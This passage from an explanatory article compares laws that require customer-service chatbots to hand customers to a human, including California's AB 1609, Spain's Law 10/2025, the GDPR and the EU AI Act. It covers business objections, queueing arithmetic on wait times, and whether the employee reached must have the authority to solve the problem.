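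Article 22 probably wouldn't help the customer in the queue, because a dispute over a double charge is seldom significant enough and the chatbot may not have decided anything. The regulation's time limit is also far longer than 15 minutes. A company must normally tell the person within a month what it has done about the request, and can extend this by two months for complex cases.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring or assessing creditworthiness. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. An ordinary customer-service chatbot is not usually high-risk. Even where Article 14 applies, it does not give the person affected a way to reach whoever oversees the system.

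| Rule | Situation | Limit on delay | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's proposal | Automated customer service | Help must be "timely" | Not yet adopted |
| California's AB 1609 | Customer service of businesses above $500 million in revenue | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | 1 January 2027 |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Customer service of basic suppliers and large companies | Three minutes for 95% of calls | Late December 2026 |
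| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions made by a machine alone | Normally one month to respond | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | None | 2 December 2027 for most uses |

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 14 would start to apply. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this to the date in the table, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

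### What businesses object to

The most detailed objections concern California's law. In a June 2026 letter on behalf of 19 business groups, the state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber, 2026) argued that a time limit would raise costs, which customers would eventually pay. It also said that employees would hurry and make more mistakes, including with customers' data, and that companies would find it harder to put a fraud victim ahead of someone with a routine question.

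A right to reach a person could also lengthen everyone's wait. AB 1609 lets customers ask for a person without trying the chatbot first, although CalChamber wanted the duty to provide one to begin only after the chatbot had failed. If an employee can clear 12 cases an hour and the number of customers rises from 9 to 10 an hour, the average wait rises from 15 minutes to 25, according to the queue formula.

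The effect is much smaller in a large company, because many employees share one queue. Suppose 100 employees can each clear 12 cases an hour, and 1,140 customers arrive in an hour. The employees are busy 95% of the time, but standard queueing formulas give an average wait of only about half a minute. AB 1609 covers only large businesses, so random clusters of requests should not make the 15-minute limit expensive to meet.

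Predictable peaks and sudden surges are more costly, and CalChamber warned that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times. If 1,500 customers an hour contact the same 100 employees for two hours, 600 are still waiting at the end, and the last of them will wait another 30 minutes. To keep that wait to 15 minutes, the company could add staff or give appointments to 300 of the 3,000 customers. Allowing appointments therefore answers much of CalChamber's objection. The company can also offer them to people with routine questions and keep its staff free for urgent ones.

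Lawmakers had already made other concessions. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier version with a five-minute limit as too rigid. The final law has the longer limit and excuses companies during emergencies, power shutoffs and technology outages, as CalChamber had asked. That exemption is reasonable when an outage cuts off the company's own phones. But many customers need help at once during an outage, and the law does not even require a message with a realistic waiting time.

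Supporters reply that companies already burden customers. Samuel Levine, DCWP's commissioner, told reporters that companies had "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote AB 1609, argues that people deserve human support "when it matters". Supporters have interests of their own. According to the California Legislature, a branch of the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill, and several unions backed it because they feared that chatbots would displace workers.

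No one has yet measured whether these rules improve service, because the limits in California and Spain are about to take effect. A useful study would compare waits, abandoned requests and resolved problems before and after the limits start, with businesses just below California's revenue threshold as a comparison group.

### A person who can solve the problem

CalChamber also asked whether the 15 minutes would end when a customer reached any employee or only one able to handle the problem, such as a fraud specialist. The final text defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the business. It does not require the agent to be able to solve the customer's problem.

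A company could therefore hire people who answer quickly, take a name and put the customer in another queue. The limits on later waits restrict this tactic but do not prevent it. A customer could wait 14 minutes for each of four employees, 56 minutes in all, without any wait exceeding a limit, and the fourth employee might still be unable to refund the second payment.

European rules deal more with the person's abilities. Guidance on the GDPR from the EU's data protection authorities says that whoever reviews an automated decision must have the authority and competence to change it. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under a similar requirement for customer service, the first employee to handle a case could still collect the facts and pass it on without having the power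 to grant a refund, provided that someone with that power receives the case within the time limit.

Spain's law goes some way towards this by requiring companies to resolve complaints within 15 working days as well as answer the phone. Brinsa notes that New York's proposed logs would not show whether the person a customer reached then corrected the charge. The count of customers who return within 72 hours would catch some failures, but a customer promised a refund may wait a week before complaining again. At Taobao, researchers counted repeat contacts over seven days, which would suit refunds better.

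A company could record when the customer asked for a person, when someone with authority to decide took up the case, and when the customer received the decision. For the double charge, the handoff delay would run from 10:00 until someone who could refund the money took up the case, even if other employees had answered in between.
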